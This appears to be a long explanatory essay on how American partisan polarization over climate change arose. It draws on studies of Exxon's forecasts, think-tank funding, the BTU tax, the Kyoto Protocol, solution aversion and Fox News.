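By then Exxon had been studying the subject for two decades. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared forecasts by the company's scientists with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the test, and they were at least as good as those of academic and government scientists. Exxon's scientists also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age and correctly predicted when warming would become detectable. Supran and colleagues note that the API had known of the danger since at least the 1950s, the coal industry since the 1960s, and Ford and General Motors since the 1970s.

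Exxon publicly exaggerated the uncertainties and criticized climate models, as Supran said in the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023). Independent scientists had made forecasts as good as Exxon's, but the company concealed how closely its own scientists agreed with them. This makes it hard to defend Exxon's public doubts as honest caution, though we can't tell from it how many people those doubts persuaded.

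### The think tanks and their scientists

Conservative think tanks had their own reasons to oppose climate policy. Brulle and Aronczyk (2019), in *Environmental Countermovements*, stress that ideology drove much of the opposition, alongside industries' wish to protect their markets. A binding treaty meant more regulation and less national control over energy. Believers in free markets and small government would have disliked that even with no stake in oil profits.

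The Marshall Institute was one of the first think tanks to write about global warming, and in 1992 it was the most active of the few that did. Its scientists had promoted Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defense program in the 1980s and later disputed the danger of ozone loss.

For *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem* (2000), the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap searched think tanks' websites for everything the think tanks had written about global warming between 1990 and 1997. They analyzed 224 documents from 14 think tanks, reading 50 to draw up a list of themes and then recording which themes appeared in each document.

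In 71% of the documents, the writers attacked the evidence for warming. In 62% they argued that climate policies would do more harm than good, usually by hurting the economy. Less often, they argued that warming would be beneficial. At this stage many writers denied that the world was warming at all. According to *Foundations of climate change denial*, a review of later research, the argument that warming was real but natural had not yet emerged.

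Some of the documents were openly partisan. Thirty-one of them (14%) called global warming a political tool of the Clinton administration. One, from the National Center for Policy Analysis, described radical environmentalism as the last refuge of many of the world's socialists. Readers could learn from such material which side conservatives were supposed to be on, without following any argument about temperatures.

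The think tanks published far more as the Kyoto conference approached. McCright and Dunlap found 27 documents from 1990 to 1995 and 197 from the next two years, including 166 from 1997. Most of the early ones were books or long policy studies, while press releases and opinion articles made up 45% of the later ones. These counts probably exaggerate the increase somewhat, because McCright and Dunlap searched in 1998, and think tanks with new websites may not have posted their old press releases. But some increase makes sense, because a treaty was about to be signed.

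Think tanks also spread environmental skepticism through books. *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation* cites a count of 141 such books published between 1972 and 2005, of which 130 had ties to conservative think tanks. Some of the books came from Australia, Canada and Europe. Books and press releases written in Washington need no translation in other English-speaking countries, which may help explain why parties there also divided over climate.

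### Hearings and newspapers

A second study, *Defeating Kyoto* (McCright and Dunlap, 2003), followed five American scientists who publicly disputed mainstream climate research: Sallie Baliunas, Robert Balling, Richard Lindzen, Patrick Michaels and Fred Singer. All but Balling held a position at one or more conservative think tanks. The five scientists wrote 20 of the 224 think-tank documents, and another 62 cited at least one of the five. None of the think tanks reprinted any of the scientists' peer-reviewed papers.

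McCright and Dunlap counted who testified at the 37 congressional hearings that dealt mainly with global warming between 1990 and 1997. Industry representatives, the five skeptics and other think-tank fellows gave less than 10% of the testimony in 1993 and 54% in 1997. McCright and Dunlap attribute the change to the 1994 election, when Republicans won both chambers of Congress, which let them call hearings and choose most of the witnesses.

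The skeptics' share of testimony also rose. By 1995 they were giving about as much testimony as all the mainstream natural scientists who appeared, not counting government administrators and environmental groups. But the counts suggest a slightly different story from the one the paper emphasizes. The five skeptics testified only a little more often after Republicans took control (six times in three years) than before (seven times in five years). The larger change was the drop in testimony by mainstream scientists, from 34 appearances in 1992 to one in 1997.

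Some Republicans now doubted even the science that the Senate had accepted unanimously in 1988. In 1995 Tom DeLay of Texas and John Doolittle of California introduced bills to repeal the faster phase-out of CFCs. At a hearing that year, a Democrat asked Doolittle which peer-reviewed research had convinced him that the case against CFCs was weak. Doolittle named Singer and said he wouldn't "get involved in a mumbo-jumbo of peer-reviewed documents".

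The pattern in newspapers was similar. McCright and Dunlap searched seven of the largest newspapers for articles on global warming that cited the five skeptics or five leading climate scientists, including Hansen and Santer. In 1990 the leading scientists appeared in 33 articles and the skeptics in 10. By 1996 and 1997 the two groups were about even. Reporters who want to be fair often quote one person on each side, which helps the smaller side most when nearly all the experts agree. But the skeptics also caught up partly because the leading scientists appeared in fewer articles in 1997 than in 1990.

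### Who paid the think tanks

Brulle published the first detailed study of the countermovement's finances in 2013. According to Drexel University's *Not Just the Koch Brothers*, he listed 118 organizations that opposed climate action and matched them with tax records and a database of foundation grants. The final sample covered 5,299 grants totaling $558 million, made by 140 foundations to 91 organizations between 2003 and 2010. Most of the largest and steadiest donors were conservative foundations that support many free-market causes, such as the Searle Freedom Trust and the Sarah Scaife Foundation.

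The 91 organizations had a combined income of just over $900 million a year. That figure covers all their work, though people sometimes quote it as the amount spent on fighting climate policy. The American Enterprise Institute and the Heritage Foundation also work on taxes, health care and defense. A think tank that spends 5% of its $80 million income on climate would add $80 million to Brulle's total, although its climate work costs $4 million. The head of DonorsTrust, a fund that passes on money from donors who want to stay anonymous, complained in Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate* that one of the fund's large annual grants to the American Enterprise Institute had nothing to do with global warming.

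In *Obstructing action* (2021), Brulle, Hall and colleagues tried to estimate what share of the organizations' spending went to climate. They collected more than 615,000 documents from the organizations' websites and used software to sort them by topic. If 5% of a group's documents in a given year were mainly about climate or energy, they counted 5% of its spending that year as climate spending.

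| | 2014 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2003–2010 | 2003–2018 |
| Organizations | 91 | 128 |
| Traceable foundation grants | $558 million | $2.65 billion |
| Money received per year, for all purposes | just over $900 million in income | $616 million in contributions |
| Estimated spending on climate and energy per year | – | $36 million |

The annual totals aren't directly comparable, partly because the later study left out trade associations. Its $36 million is also a rough figure, because a press release and a year-long research project each count as one document, and not everything a think tank writes about energy attacks climate policy. The study reports a climate share of about 8%, but its dollar figures give about 6%. Even so, $36 million is a much better guide than $900 million to what these organizations spent on climate. The estimate peaked at $57 million in 2012 and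 then declined.

The share of the money that came from fossil-fuel companies is hard to determine because 74% of the contributions in the later study came from unidentified sources. ExxonMobil and the foundations linked to Koch Industries, an oil and chemicals conglomerate, were major donors until 2007 and then stopped making traceable grants to these organizations. In 2013, an Exxon spokesman told Scientific American that the risk of climate change was clear and warranted action.

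The think tanks didn't follow. McCright and Dunlap had already noticed in 2003 that companies were adapting while the conservative movement held to its position from before Kyoto. They argued that companies respond to profits, while the think tanks' objections were ideological. If so, the companies helped start opposition that they couldn't later stop. The think tanks were also much closer to one party than the Global Climate Coalition had been, because their staff often moved into Republican administrations and back.

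### Corporate funding and the content of the message

The sociologist Justin Farrell looked for signs that corporate donors affected what the countermovement produced. In *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement* (2015), he mapped a network of 4,556 people and 164 organizations and collected all 40,785 documents the organizations had written about climate between 1993 and 2013. Groups that had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch foundations were more central in the network, meaning they more often connected groups that had no direct link.

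Farrell then measured how closely each organization's language matched that of three newspapers, presidents and members of Congress. The method turns each text into a list of numbers based on how often it contains certain words, and then calculates

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Suppose text A contains "uncertain" three times and "cost" once, while text B contains "uncertain" once and "cost" three times. The top of the fraction is 3×1 + 1×3 = 6. The length of each list is √(3² + 1²) = √10, so the bottom is 10 and the similarity is 0.6. Two texts with the same mix of words score 1, and two with no words in common score 0. (Farrell first simplified the word counts so that texts using related words would also count as similar.)

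Newspaper language became more like the countermovement's over the period, and groups with ExxonMobil or Koch money used language closer to the newspapers' than other groups. This held after Farrell accounted for the groups' assets, type and age. A group's position in the network differed according to whether it had received any of this money, but the amount made no clear difference. Farrell's 2016 companion paper, *Corporate Funding and Ideological Polarization About Climate Change*, found that funded groups were also more likely to produce polarizing material and that they emphasized different topics from unfunded groups.

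These correlations have several possible explanations. ExxonMobil may have chosen groups that were already prominent and combative. Shared vocabulary doesn't prove influence, since think tanks write about whatever is in the news, and an article rebutting a think tank would use many of the same words. Farrell found no increase in similarity between the think tanks' language and speeches in Congress, where one might expect the think tanks to have had the most influence. But Farrell measured the two parties together, so Republicans could have moved closer to the think tanks' language while Democrats moved further away. A later attempt to connect donors with particular claims, in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, used only 14 observations.

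### Campaign donations

Energy companies also gave money directly to politicians. According to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political donations, Republicans received roughly 60% of the oil and gas industry's federal contributions in the 1990 election cycle and not much more in 1994. Their share rose to about three-quarters in 1996 and about 90% in 2012. By then coal companies were also giving about 90% of their contributions to Republicans.

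The jump between 1994 and 1996 followed the Republican takeover of Congress, and businesses generally give more to the party in power. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Republicans still received about three-quarters of the oil and gas money when Democrats controlled Congress from 2007 to 2010. The industry had evidently come to see the Republicans as its ally, which fits Karol's account of changing party coalitions. The main shift in donations came before Republican and Democratic voters had moved far apart. We can't tell from the donations whether the money changed Republican positions or rewarded them, but it probably did both.

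### Evidence about the effect on voters

McCright and Dunlap believe the think tanks played a decisive role in keeping the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol, but they concluded that the campaign had not significantly changed public opinion. In two national polls in 1998, large majorities said global warming was a real problem and supported ratifying the treaty. In 1997, when the think tanks published most of their documents, Republican and Democratic voters still barely differed on whether warming had begun.

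The campaign may have worked slowly, but that would not explain why the parties diverged. Newspaper readers of both parties saw the skeptics quoted, so if this had been enough to create doubt, Democrats should have become more doubtful too. Instead, over the next decade Democrats became much more likely to say that warming had begun, while Republicans became only slightly less likely to. The countermovement could still have mattered a great deal if it kept Republicans from becoming convinced as well, but judging that requires guessing what they would have thought without it.

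The main rival explanation is that Republican voters took their cues from politicians and broadcasters. The two explanations overlap, because those politicians and broadcasters needed a source for their arguments. In the 2009 House debate on a climate bill, for example, Republicans repeatedly cited Heritage Foundation studies of the bill's cost, according to transcripts reviewed by Scientific American. A Heritage fellow told the magazine it was "partly true" that think tanks had prolonged the climate debate by raising doubts, while Lindzen said they had "relatively little" influence.

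None of these studies compared voters who had encountered the think tanks' arguments with similar voters who hadn't, so they can't establish how much the arguments influenced voters. The countermovement's effect is also hard to separate from other causes of polarization, since Antonio and Brulle (2011) describe the climate split as entwined with a broader partisan divide that intensified from the late 1990s. There is much stronger evidence that the countermovement gave Republican politicians arguments, witnesses and studies to use once they had decided to oppose climate policy.

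## 1993–1997: the energy tax, the Kyoto Protocol and dislike of the proposed solutions

In February 1993, President Bill Clinton proposed a tax on nearly all the energy Americans used. In 1997, the Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on the greenhouse gases of industrialized countries. Unlike the climate treaty of 1992, both would have raised costs for most American households. One explanation for the partisan split is that Republicans came to doubt the problem because they disliked these solutions.

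### The BTU tax

Clinton's tax was part of a plan to cut the federal deficit by $500 billion. Dawn Erlandson, who worked for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, wrote in *The BTU Tax Experience* (1994) that higher income taxes on the wealthy would not raise enough, so the administration had to choose between a broad tax on consumption and a broad tax on energy. Vice President Al Gore pushed for the energy tax because it would also reduce pollution.

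A carbon tax would have charged each fuel according to the carbon dioxide it releases. The administration rejected that option because it needed Robert Byrd, the senator from coal-rich West Virginia, to help pass the rest of its program. It also ruled out a gasoline tax, which Clinton had called "back-breaking" during the campaign. That left a tax on the heat content of fuels, measured in British thermal units (BTUs).

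The proposed energy tax was 60 cents per million BTUs for oil and 26 cents for coal, natural gas, nuclear power and hydroelectricity, according to Reason's *Taxes* (1993), an article in a libertarian magazine that opposed the tax. Wind, solar and geothermal power would have been exempt. A gallon of gasoline contains about 125,000 BTUs, so its price would have risen by about 7.5 cents.

For the same amount of heat, coal releases about 80% more carbon dioxide than natural gas, and oil about 35% more. The table compares the BTU tax with a carbon tax that would have cost users of natural gas the same amount.

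| Cents per million BTUs | BTU tax | Equivalent carbon tax |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 26 | about 47 |
| Oil | 60 | about 35 |
| Natural gas | 26 | 26 |
| Nuclear and hydroelectric power | 26 | 0 |
| Wind, solar and geothermal power | 0 | 0 |

As a climate policy, the BTU tax was too easy on coal and too hard on nuclear plants and dams, which emit almost no carbon dioxide. *Reason* magazine pointed out that electricity bills would rise more in homes supplied by nuclear plants than in those supplied by coal plants. The Environmental Protection Agency projected that the tax would reduce pollution by only tenths of a percent. Still, *Energy Taxes* (Goulder 1994) found that, of the eight pollutants it examined, carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxides would have fallen by the largest percentages.

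### Exemptions and defeat

The energy tax had some business support at first. Some chief executives pledged to back it, and the Los Angeles Times reported that two oil companies, Arco and Unocal, supported it. Its prospects worsened once nearly every industry worked out what it would have to pay.

Senators from corn-growing states wanted to exempt ethanol, which is made from corn, from the energy tax. The Senate rejected two amendments that would have done so, but the Treasury had already agreed to the exemption. Erlandson considers that concession the fatal mistake, because it showed that the administration would give up parts of its plan without a fight. Less than a week later, Western Democrats got Clinton to drop an increase in grazing fees from the same package. The Treasury then removed the higher oil rate from home heating oil, which mattered to the Northeast. Utilities that relied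 on dams asked for a lower rate, aluminum makers argued that electricity should be exempt because it was a raw material for them, and farmers wanted relief for diesel.

Each exemption reduced the energy tax's revenue and environmental benefit, the two reasons for having the tax, and gave other industries a precedent to cite. Large environmental groups eventually decided that their members wouldn't be excited about fighting for what was left.

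In April the National Association of Manufacturers, which had set up the Global Climate Coalition four years earlier, formed another coalition to fight the tax. It grew to more than 1,000 members and concentrated on five energy-intensive states. The association's president said the tax would cost as many as 600,000 jobs, while an energy-efficiency group calculated that it would create at least 40,000. The American Petroleum Institute pledged nearly $5 million to defeat the tax. Companies that sold energy-saving equipment stayed out of the debate, though they might have gained from the tax. DuPont, by contrast, had accepted limits on CFCs, expecting to profit from substitutes.

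The House passed the budget, including the tax, by 219 to 213 on May 27. Republicans held 176 seats, so more than 30 Democrats must have voted against the budget. Charles Stenholm, a Texas Democrat, later said he had voted for the tax "because I knew it would never become law".

Democrats had an 11 to 9 majority on the Senate Finance Committee, and all the Republicans opposed the plan because they thought it contained too many tax increases. One Democrat could therefore block it, and David Boren of Oklahoma, an oil state, did. The committee replaced the BTU tax with an extra 4.3 cents per gallon on gasoline.

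The parties divided over the budget, but the fight was mainly about taxes. Erlandson describes the opponents' case as one about jobs and competitiveness, which they could make without disputing that the world was warming. As with acid rain, Democrats from states that produced fossil fuels had the decisive votes.

### The 1994 election

Republicans won the House in November 1994 for the first time in 40 years. Members who had supported the BTU tax "suffered politically", according to AI Impacts, which lists opposition to climate policy as a factor in the Republican win. This is plausible, since House Democrats had cast an unpopular vote for a tax that the Senate then dropped. But AI Impacts does not measure how many votes or seats Democrats lost because of the tax.

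The BTU tax's effect on the 1994 House elections would be hard to measure. The House voted on the tax as part of a budget that also raised income taxes, so a Democrat who lost after supporting the budget may have lost because of any part of it. The BTU tax never took effect, and the gasoline tax that replaced it was smaller. Voters were also reacting to Clinton's failed health care plan and to a ban on assault weapons, which the National Rifle Association campaigned against. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections. The tax may have tipped some close races in energy-producing districts, but there is little reason to think it decided who controlled the House.

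It probably affected politicians more. Republicans had seen that they could attack an energy tax at little risk, and Democrats now knew that their own colleagues might abandon them.

### The Kyoto Protocol

The next proposal came from the UN climate negotiations. In Berlin in 1995, governments, including the Clinton administration, agreed that the next treaty would limit industrialized countries' emissions but add no new commitments for developing countries. They reasoned that rich countries had produced most past emissions and could better afford to go first.

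The Senate unanimously rejected that principle in July 1997, before the treaty existed. The nonbinding Byrd–Hagel resolution stated that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that limited industrialized countries' emissions without specific, scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period.

Senators who opposed any binding treaty could vote for the resolution, but so could senators who wanted emissions limits and thought such limits would achieve little without China and India. The vote therefore doesn't show how many senators would have accepted a treaty that met the resolution's first condition.

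The protocol that governments adopted in Kyoto in December 1997 failed that test. It required industrialized countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, but set no targets for developing countries. The American target was 7% below 1990 levels. By 1997, American emissions were already about 10% above their 1990 level, so meeting the target meant cutting them by roughly 15%. Countries could meet part of their targets by trading emissions permits, an idea American negotiators had borrowed from the acid rain program.

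Gore flew to Kyoto to rescue the talks, which were close to collapse. The administration signed the protocol in 1998, but Clinton said he would not submit it to the Senate until major developing countries agreed to take part. They didn't, and he never submitted it. No senator had voted against the resolution five months before Kyoto, so the treaty had almost no chance of getting the 67 votes it needed.

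AI Impacts is unsure whether to blame the Senate for limiting what the negotiators could agree to or the administration for ignoring the Senate. The Berlin agreement suggests that the administration created much of the problem in 1995, when it accepted an exemption that senators of both parties opposed. Reversing that decision in 1997 might have ended the talks.

### Opinion before and after the Kyoto debate

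The Clinton administration began a public campaign for the treaty with a White House conference on October 6, 1997. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000), in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, measured public opinion before and after the conference. Interviewers telephoned 688 adults between September 17 and October 5, and asked another 725 the same questions between December 20 and February 13.

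News coverage grew in between. The researchers found 12 television stories about global warming from July to September and 224 from October to December, while newspaper stories rose from 214 to 519. Most of the later stories included someone asserting that warming was real. Only 15% of the newspaper stories and 8% of the television stories included an expression of doubt.

Opinion among the public as a whole barely changed. The share who thought the world had probably been warming rose from 77% to 79%, and the share who expected future warming rose from 74% to 75%. About a third thought warming would be a very or extremely serious national problem, both before and after. The share willing to pay higher utility bills to reduce air pollution fell from 77% to 72%.

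But people who called themselves strong Democrats or strong Republicans moved apart.

| | Strong Democrats, before → after | Strong Republicans, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming has been happening | 73% → 87% | 68% → 69% | 5 → 18 |
| Warming will happen in the future | 75% → 77% | 66% → 55% | 9 → 22 |
| Government should limit air pollution by businesses | 88% → 94% | 84% → 80% | 4 → 14 |
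| Countries receiving US aid should have to cut air pollution | 74% → 84% | 67% → 70% | 7 → 14 |

Krosnick and colleagues conclude that people took cues from the leaders they trusted, which would explain why the same news coverage had different effects on the two groups. After the debate, 65% of people said they had thought about global warming, up from 54%, but the share who felt they knew much about it did not rise. People may have learned their party's position without learning much about the climate.

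Nearly all the new gap on whether warming had already happened came from changes among Democrats, while most of the new gap on future warming came from changes among Republicans. Few people are likely to have changed party over such a short period, so real changes of opinion explain these gaps better than they explain the Gallup trends over decades.

The numbers are less precise than they look, because strong partisans were a minority of each sample. The four gaps grew by between 7 and 13 points, but if each survey reached about 100 strong Democrats and 100 strong Republicans, which would be typical for polls of this size, the change in any one gap would have a margin of error of about 17 points. The growth in all four gaps is reassuring, but the same people answered all the questions, so the results aren't independent.

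### Solution aversion

*Solution Aversion* (2014), by the psychologists Campbell and Kay, tested whether people doubt a problem when they dislike its remedy. Three of its four studies were on environmental problems and one was on crime.

In the main climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then evaluated a policy to deal with it. Some read about regulation, such as a carbon tax, and others about a free-market approach, such as innovative green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation believed temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted, compared with 55% of those who read about the free-market approach, according to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014). The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

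The crime experiment produced the reverse pattern. People who favoured gun control played down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws. This suggests that liberals also play down a problem when they dislike the proposed solution.

The experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each. Even if the climate experiment had 188 and half were Republicans, each group would have had only about 47 Republicans, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 50 points. The researchers called for larger samples.

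Some support comes from a larger study of geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight back into space). Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England for *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*. An earlier version by Kahan, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, reports that people became less polarized over the evidence for climate change when they learned that geoengineering was a possible remedy. Most later experiments have found that information about geoengineering has little effect on climate attitudes, though they mainly measured support for cutting emissions.

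Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, tested whether a broader tendency to believe what is convenient explains climate denial. They submitted their hypotheses and methods for review before collecting data from 4,000 American adults, and found no evidence for this explanation. They didn't repeat Campbell and Kay's comparison of remedies, so the earlier result could still be right, but their finding makes the general theory less convincing.

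### Did the remedies cause the split?

Dislike of the remedies explains fairly well how politicians and companies behaved. Republican senators had praised the 1992 treaty because it set no binding limits, and the first proposals with real costs met fierce resistance. But many Democrats in Congress disliked the same proposals. A Democrat blocked the BTU tax, and every Democrat who voted on the Byrd–Hagel resolution supported it. If disliking a remedy were enough to make people doubt the science, coal-state and oil-state Democrats should have come to doubt it too.

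The theory fits voters less well. After the Kyoto debate, 80% of strong Republicans still wanted the government to limit air pollution by businesses, but only 55% expected the world to get warmer. Strong Republicans were not generally hostile to regulation, then. But the pollution question didn't mention carbon dioxide or a treaty, so some of them may have objected to Kyoto in particular.

Campbell and Kay ran their experiments long after the parties had taken sides, so their results are hard to apply to the 1990s. By 2014, a Republican who read about a carbon tax could recognize it as a Democratic policy. The 33-point difference might therefore reflect dislike of taxes, dislike of Democrats or both. *Conservative Opposition to Climate Policy May be Partially Threat-Based* (Jylhä, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether conservatives see climate policy as a threat. Judging by the title,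 this seems to be only part of the explanation.

Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) give more weight to who proposes a policy. In their 2014 and 2016 national surveys, most Republicans believed in climate change, though less strongly than Democrats did. An experiment and interviews with four former members of Congress suggested that voters and politicians support policies their own party proposes.

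This fits the events of 1997 better than solution aversion alone. Kyoto gave Republicans a costly treaty to oppose, but it also made a Democratic president and vice president the country's most prominent advocates for climate action. The remedies probably contributed to the split mainly by forcing politicians to take sides publicly, which showed voters where each party stood. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling some participants that Republicans had proposed a carbon tax and others that Democrats had proposed the free-market remedy, then asking both groups how much warming they expected.

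## 1997–2010: Al Gore, Fox News, talk radio and the growth of Republican doubt

In 2001, 49% of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun, about the same share as in 1997. By 2010 the share had fallen to 29%. Climate scientists had grown more confident over those years, so something other than the evidence must have changed Republicans' minds.

Researchers have two main explanations for the growth of Republican doubt. One is that conservative broadcasters spread doubt to an audience that trusted them. In *Sources and Amplifiers of Climate Change Denial*, Dunlap and Brulle (2020) call casting doubt a crucial strategy of opponents of climate policy, who first stressed uncertainty and later attacked climate science itself. The other explanation is that Republicans turned against the cause because its best-known advocates were Democrats, above all Al Gore.

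If broadcasters caused Republican doubt, advocates should try to reach conservative audiences and answer it. But if backlash caused it, having a famous Democrat answer the doubts could strengthen them.

### Talk radio and Fox News

Rush Limbaugh's radio show went national on August 1, 1988, less than six weeks after James Hansen's Senate testimony. A year earlier, the Federal Communications Commission had stopped enforcing the Fairness Doctrine, so stations no longer had to air contrasting views on controversial subjects. Limbaugh mocked "environmentalist wackos" and had millions of listeners well before the Kyoto debate.

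Researchers can now use software to study talk radio in bulk, though only for much more recent years. Vandeweerdt (2020), in *Identities and issue opinions*, analyzed almost 2 million hours of broadcasts from hundreds of shows. After an event such as a hurricane, liberal and conservative hosts both talked far more about related issues such as climate change, but the large gap between their positions barely narrowed. The extra coverage could therefore push their audiences further apart instead of persuading doubters.

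Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News on October 7, 1996, with 17 million subscribers. Roger Ailes, who ran it, had advised Richard Nixon and Ronald Reagan and had worked on Limbaugh's television show. Hart (2005) recounts in *Global Warming and Propaganda on Cable News* that Ailes wanted to attract viewers who thought the news media leaned left, many of whom already listened to conservative talk radio. By 2004 Fox was the most popular cable news channel.

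Hart examined every prime-time transcript about global warming from Fox and CNN between 1998 and 2004. Fox expressed skepticism significantly more often than CNN and interviewed a higher ratio of skeptics to advocates of action. Both channels covered the subject most in 2001, the year President George W. Bush withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol.

Murdoch's outlets abroad took a similar line. Big Think's *Study Maps the Relationship Between Cable News and Climate Change Perceptions* describes research by the Australian David McKnight on Murdoch's outlets in Britain, Australia and the United States from 1997 to 2007. McKnight found that they tended to portray the scientific consensus as political correctness and its critics as brave dissenters. This may help explain why climate also divided parties in other English-speaking countries.

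Fox did not always dismiss global warming. In November 2005 it broadcast a special on the subject. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that received money from ExxonMobil, attacked the program before it aired, according to the liberal watchdog Media Matters. The institute complained that Fox planned to run a disclaimer admitting that the program left out alternative views. So at least once, conservative activists pressed Fox to be more skeptical instead of following its lead.

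Lauren Feldman and colleagues found 269 prime-time program-hours from 2007 and 2008 that discussed climate change substantively: 182 on Fox, 66 on CNN and 21 on MSNBC. Two graduate students rated each hour as dismissive if at least 80% of its content challenged the reality, severity or human causes of warming, or the need to act, and as accepting if at least 80% affirmed them.

About 60% of Fox's hours on global warming were dismissive and 20% were accepting, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Republicans who watch CNN believe in global warming. Fox News?* (2012). On CNN and MSNBC, more than 70% were accepting. Because Fox covered the subject so much more, the three channels together broadcast about 110 dismissive hours and about 100 accepting ones.

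Fox still stood out in 2013. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Science or Spin* found something misleading in 72% of Fox's segments on climate science that year, compared with 30% of CNN's and 8% of MSNBC's, according to Grist's *Only 28 percent of Fox News climate segments are accurate*. The test was strict, because one misleading statement counted against a whole segment.

Most other news organizations had stopped giving skeptics equal space by then. In 2008 and 2009, about nine in ten articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and on CNN's website reflected the expert view that humans were warming the planet. About eight in ten of the Wall Street Journal's news articles did too, but its opinion pages strongly dismissed the problem.

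*Mass media and political polarization in the United States* (Stecula, 2018) goes further, concluding that even conservative media did not overwhelmingly promote skeptics, industry groups or organizations that denied climate change. Feldman rated the overall tone of evening programs on three channels over two years, while Stecula looked at who appeared in a much broader range of news. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a Fox host can ridicule global warming without quoting a skeptical scientist.

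### What cable viewers believed

Feldman and colleagues also surveyed 2,164 adults in October and November 2008. They used five questions to measure how far people accepted global warming, including whether they thought scientists agreed about it and whether they thought humans were causing it. People who watched more Fox were more doubtful, and people who watched more CNN or MSNBC were less doubtful. Both patterns held after the researchers accounted for party, ideology, religion, attitudes to science and other media use.

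Republicans who often watched Fox were more doubtful about climate change than other Republicans, while those who often watched CNN or MSNBC held views much closer to those of Democrats. Democrats' views varied little by channel.

But people choose what to watch. In a group of 50 Republicans who doubt global warming and 50 who believe in it, 40 of the doubters might watch Fox because it agrees with them, and ten of the believers might watch it too. A survey would then find that 80% of Fox viewers doubt global warming, compared with 20% of the other Republicans, even if Fox had never changed anyone's mind. Statistical controls help only if they capture the reasons people choose a channel. Feldman and colleagues acknowledged that the Republicans who watched CNN and MSNBC may simply have been less conservative.

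A panel study partly avoids this problem because researchers question the same people more than once and can compare each person's answers with their earlier ones. *An attack on science* (Hmielowski and colleagues, 2014) used a national panel from 2008 and 2011. People who used more conservative media came to trust scientists less, and those who trusted scientists less became less certain that warming was happening. Among people who used other media, both trust and certainty rose.

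This is a plausible account of how the doubt spread, because viewers can come to distrust scientists without following an argument about temperature records. But a panel study can't rule out that something else changed both what people watched and what they believed. Someone who became more conservative after Barack Obama's election in 2008, for example, might have started watching Fox and doubting climate scientists at about the same time.

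### Natural experiments with Fox News

In the late 1990s cable companies, rather than viewers, decided which towns received Fox News. This created a natural experiment in how the channel affected voting. *The Fox News Effect* (2007), by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, compared voting in 9,256 towns, about 20% of which had Fox by November 2000. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in those towns than in similar towns without Fox.

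Cable companies' decisions weren't completely random. Hart recounts that Rudy Giuliani, New York's Republican mayor, pressured Time Warner into carrying Fox in the city. In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu instead used the accident of channel numbering, since people watch a channel more if it has a low number. They estimated that watching Fox for an extra 2.5 minutes a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 points.

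These studies are good evidence that Fox persuaded people as well as attracting those who already agreed with it. But they measured votes, and it's hard to infer from votes how Fox changed beliefs about the climate. Few people choose a president because of global warming, and changing someone's opinion on a subject they rarely think about may be easier than changing their vote.

The share of Republicans who said warming had begun fell by 20 points between 2001 and 2010. Suppose, as a rough guess, that one in five Republicans watched Fox regularly, and that watching made them 30 points less likely to say so. Fox would then have directly caused a drop of 6 points among all Republicans. It could account for the whole decline only if its audience or its effect was much larger than this, or if its viewers passed their doubts on to others.

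Stecula's survey research suggests that Fox News had a limited direct effect. Fox seemed to reduce support for government action on greenhouse gases only among a small group of "purists" who got their news almost entirely from conservative outlets. Most Republicans didn't belong to this group.

People may also have influenced one another. A 2025 working paper cowritten by Zhehao Wang modeled climate opinion in American counties from 1990 to 2024 and found that social pressure shaped it much more than news coverage did. But neighbors have other things in common, such as jobs and local weather, so the effect of social pressure is also hard to measure from county data.

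Fox can't explain how the split began, either. Strong Democrats and strong Republicans had already moved apart in the autumn of 1997, when the channel was a year old and unavailable in most of the country. Limbaugh is a more plausible cause for those years, but there is no comparable natural experiment to measure his show's effect.

### Al Gore and *An Inconvenient Truth*

Gore had held hearings on the greenhouse effect as a young congressman and published a bestselling book on the environment, *Earth in the Balance*, in 1992. When he ran for vice president that year, President George H. W. Bush mocked him as "Ozone Man", four months after signing the UN climate convention.

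In 2000 Gore lost the presidency to George W. Bush after a Florida recount that went to the Supreme Court. So when *An Inconvenient Truth* opened in May 2006, its presenter was someone almost half the country's voters had recently opposed for president. The film combines Gore's lectures on climate science with scenes from his life, including the recount, so Republican viewers could hardly avoid being reminded that he was a Democrat.

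The film earned about $24 million in American cinemas, which is fewer than 4 million tickets at the average price of the time, in a country of about 300 million people. Others saw it on DVD or television, but most Americans probably knew of it mainly from the news.

The film does seem to have affected those who saw it. The psychologist Jessica Nolan surveyed viewers for a 2010 paper, *An Inconvenient Truth Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*. After watching, people knew more about the causes of warming, worried more about the environment and were more willing to cut their own emissions, but their willingness didn't necessarily lead them to act.

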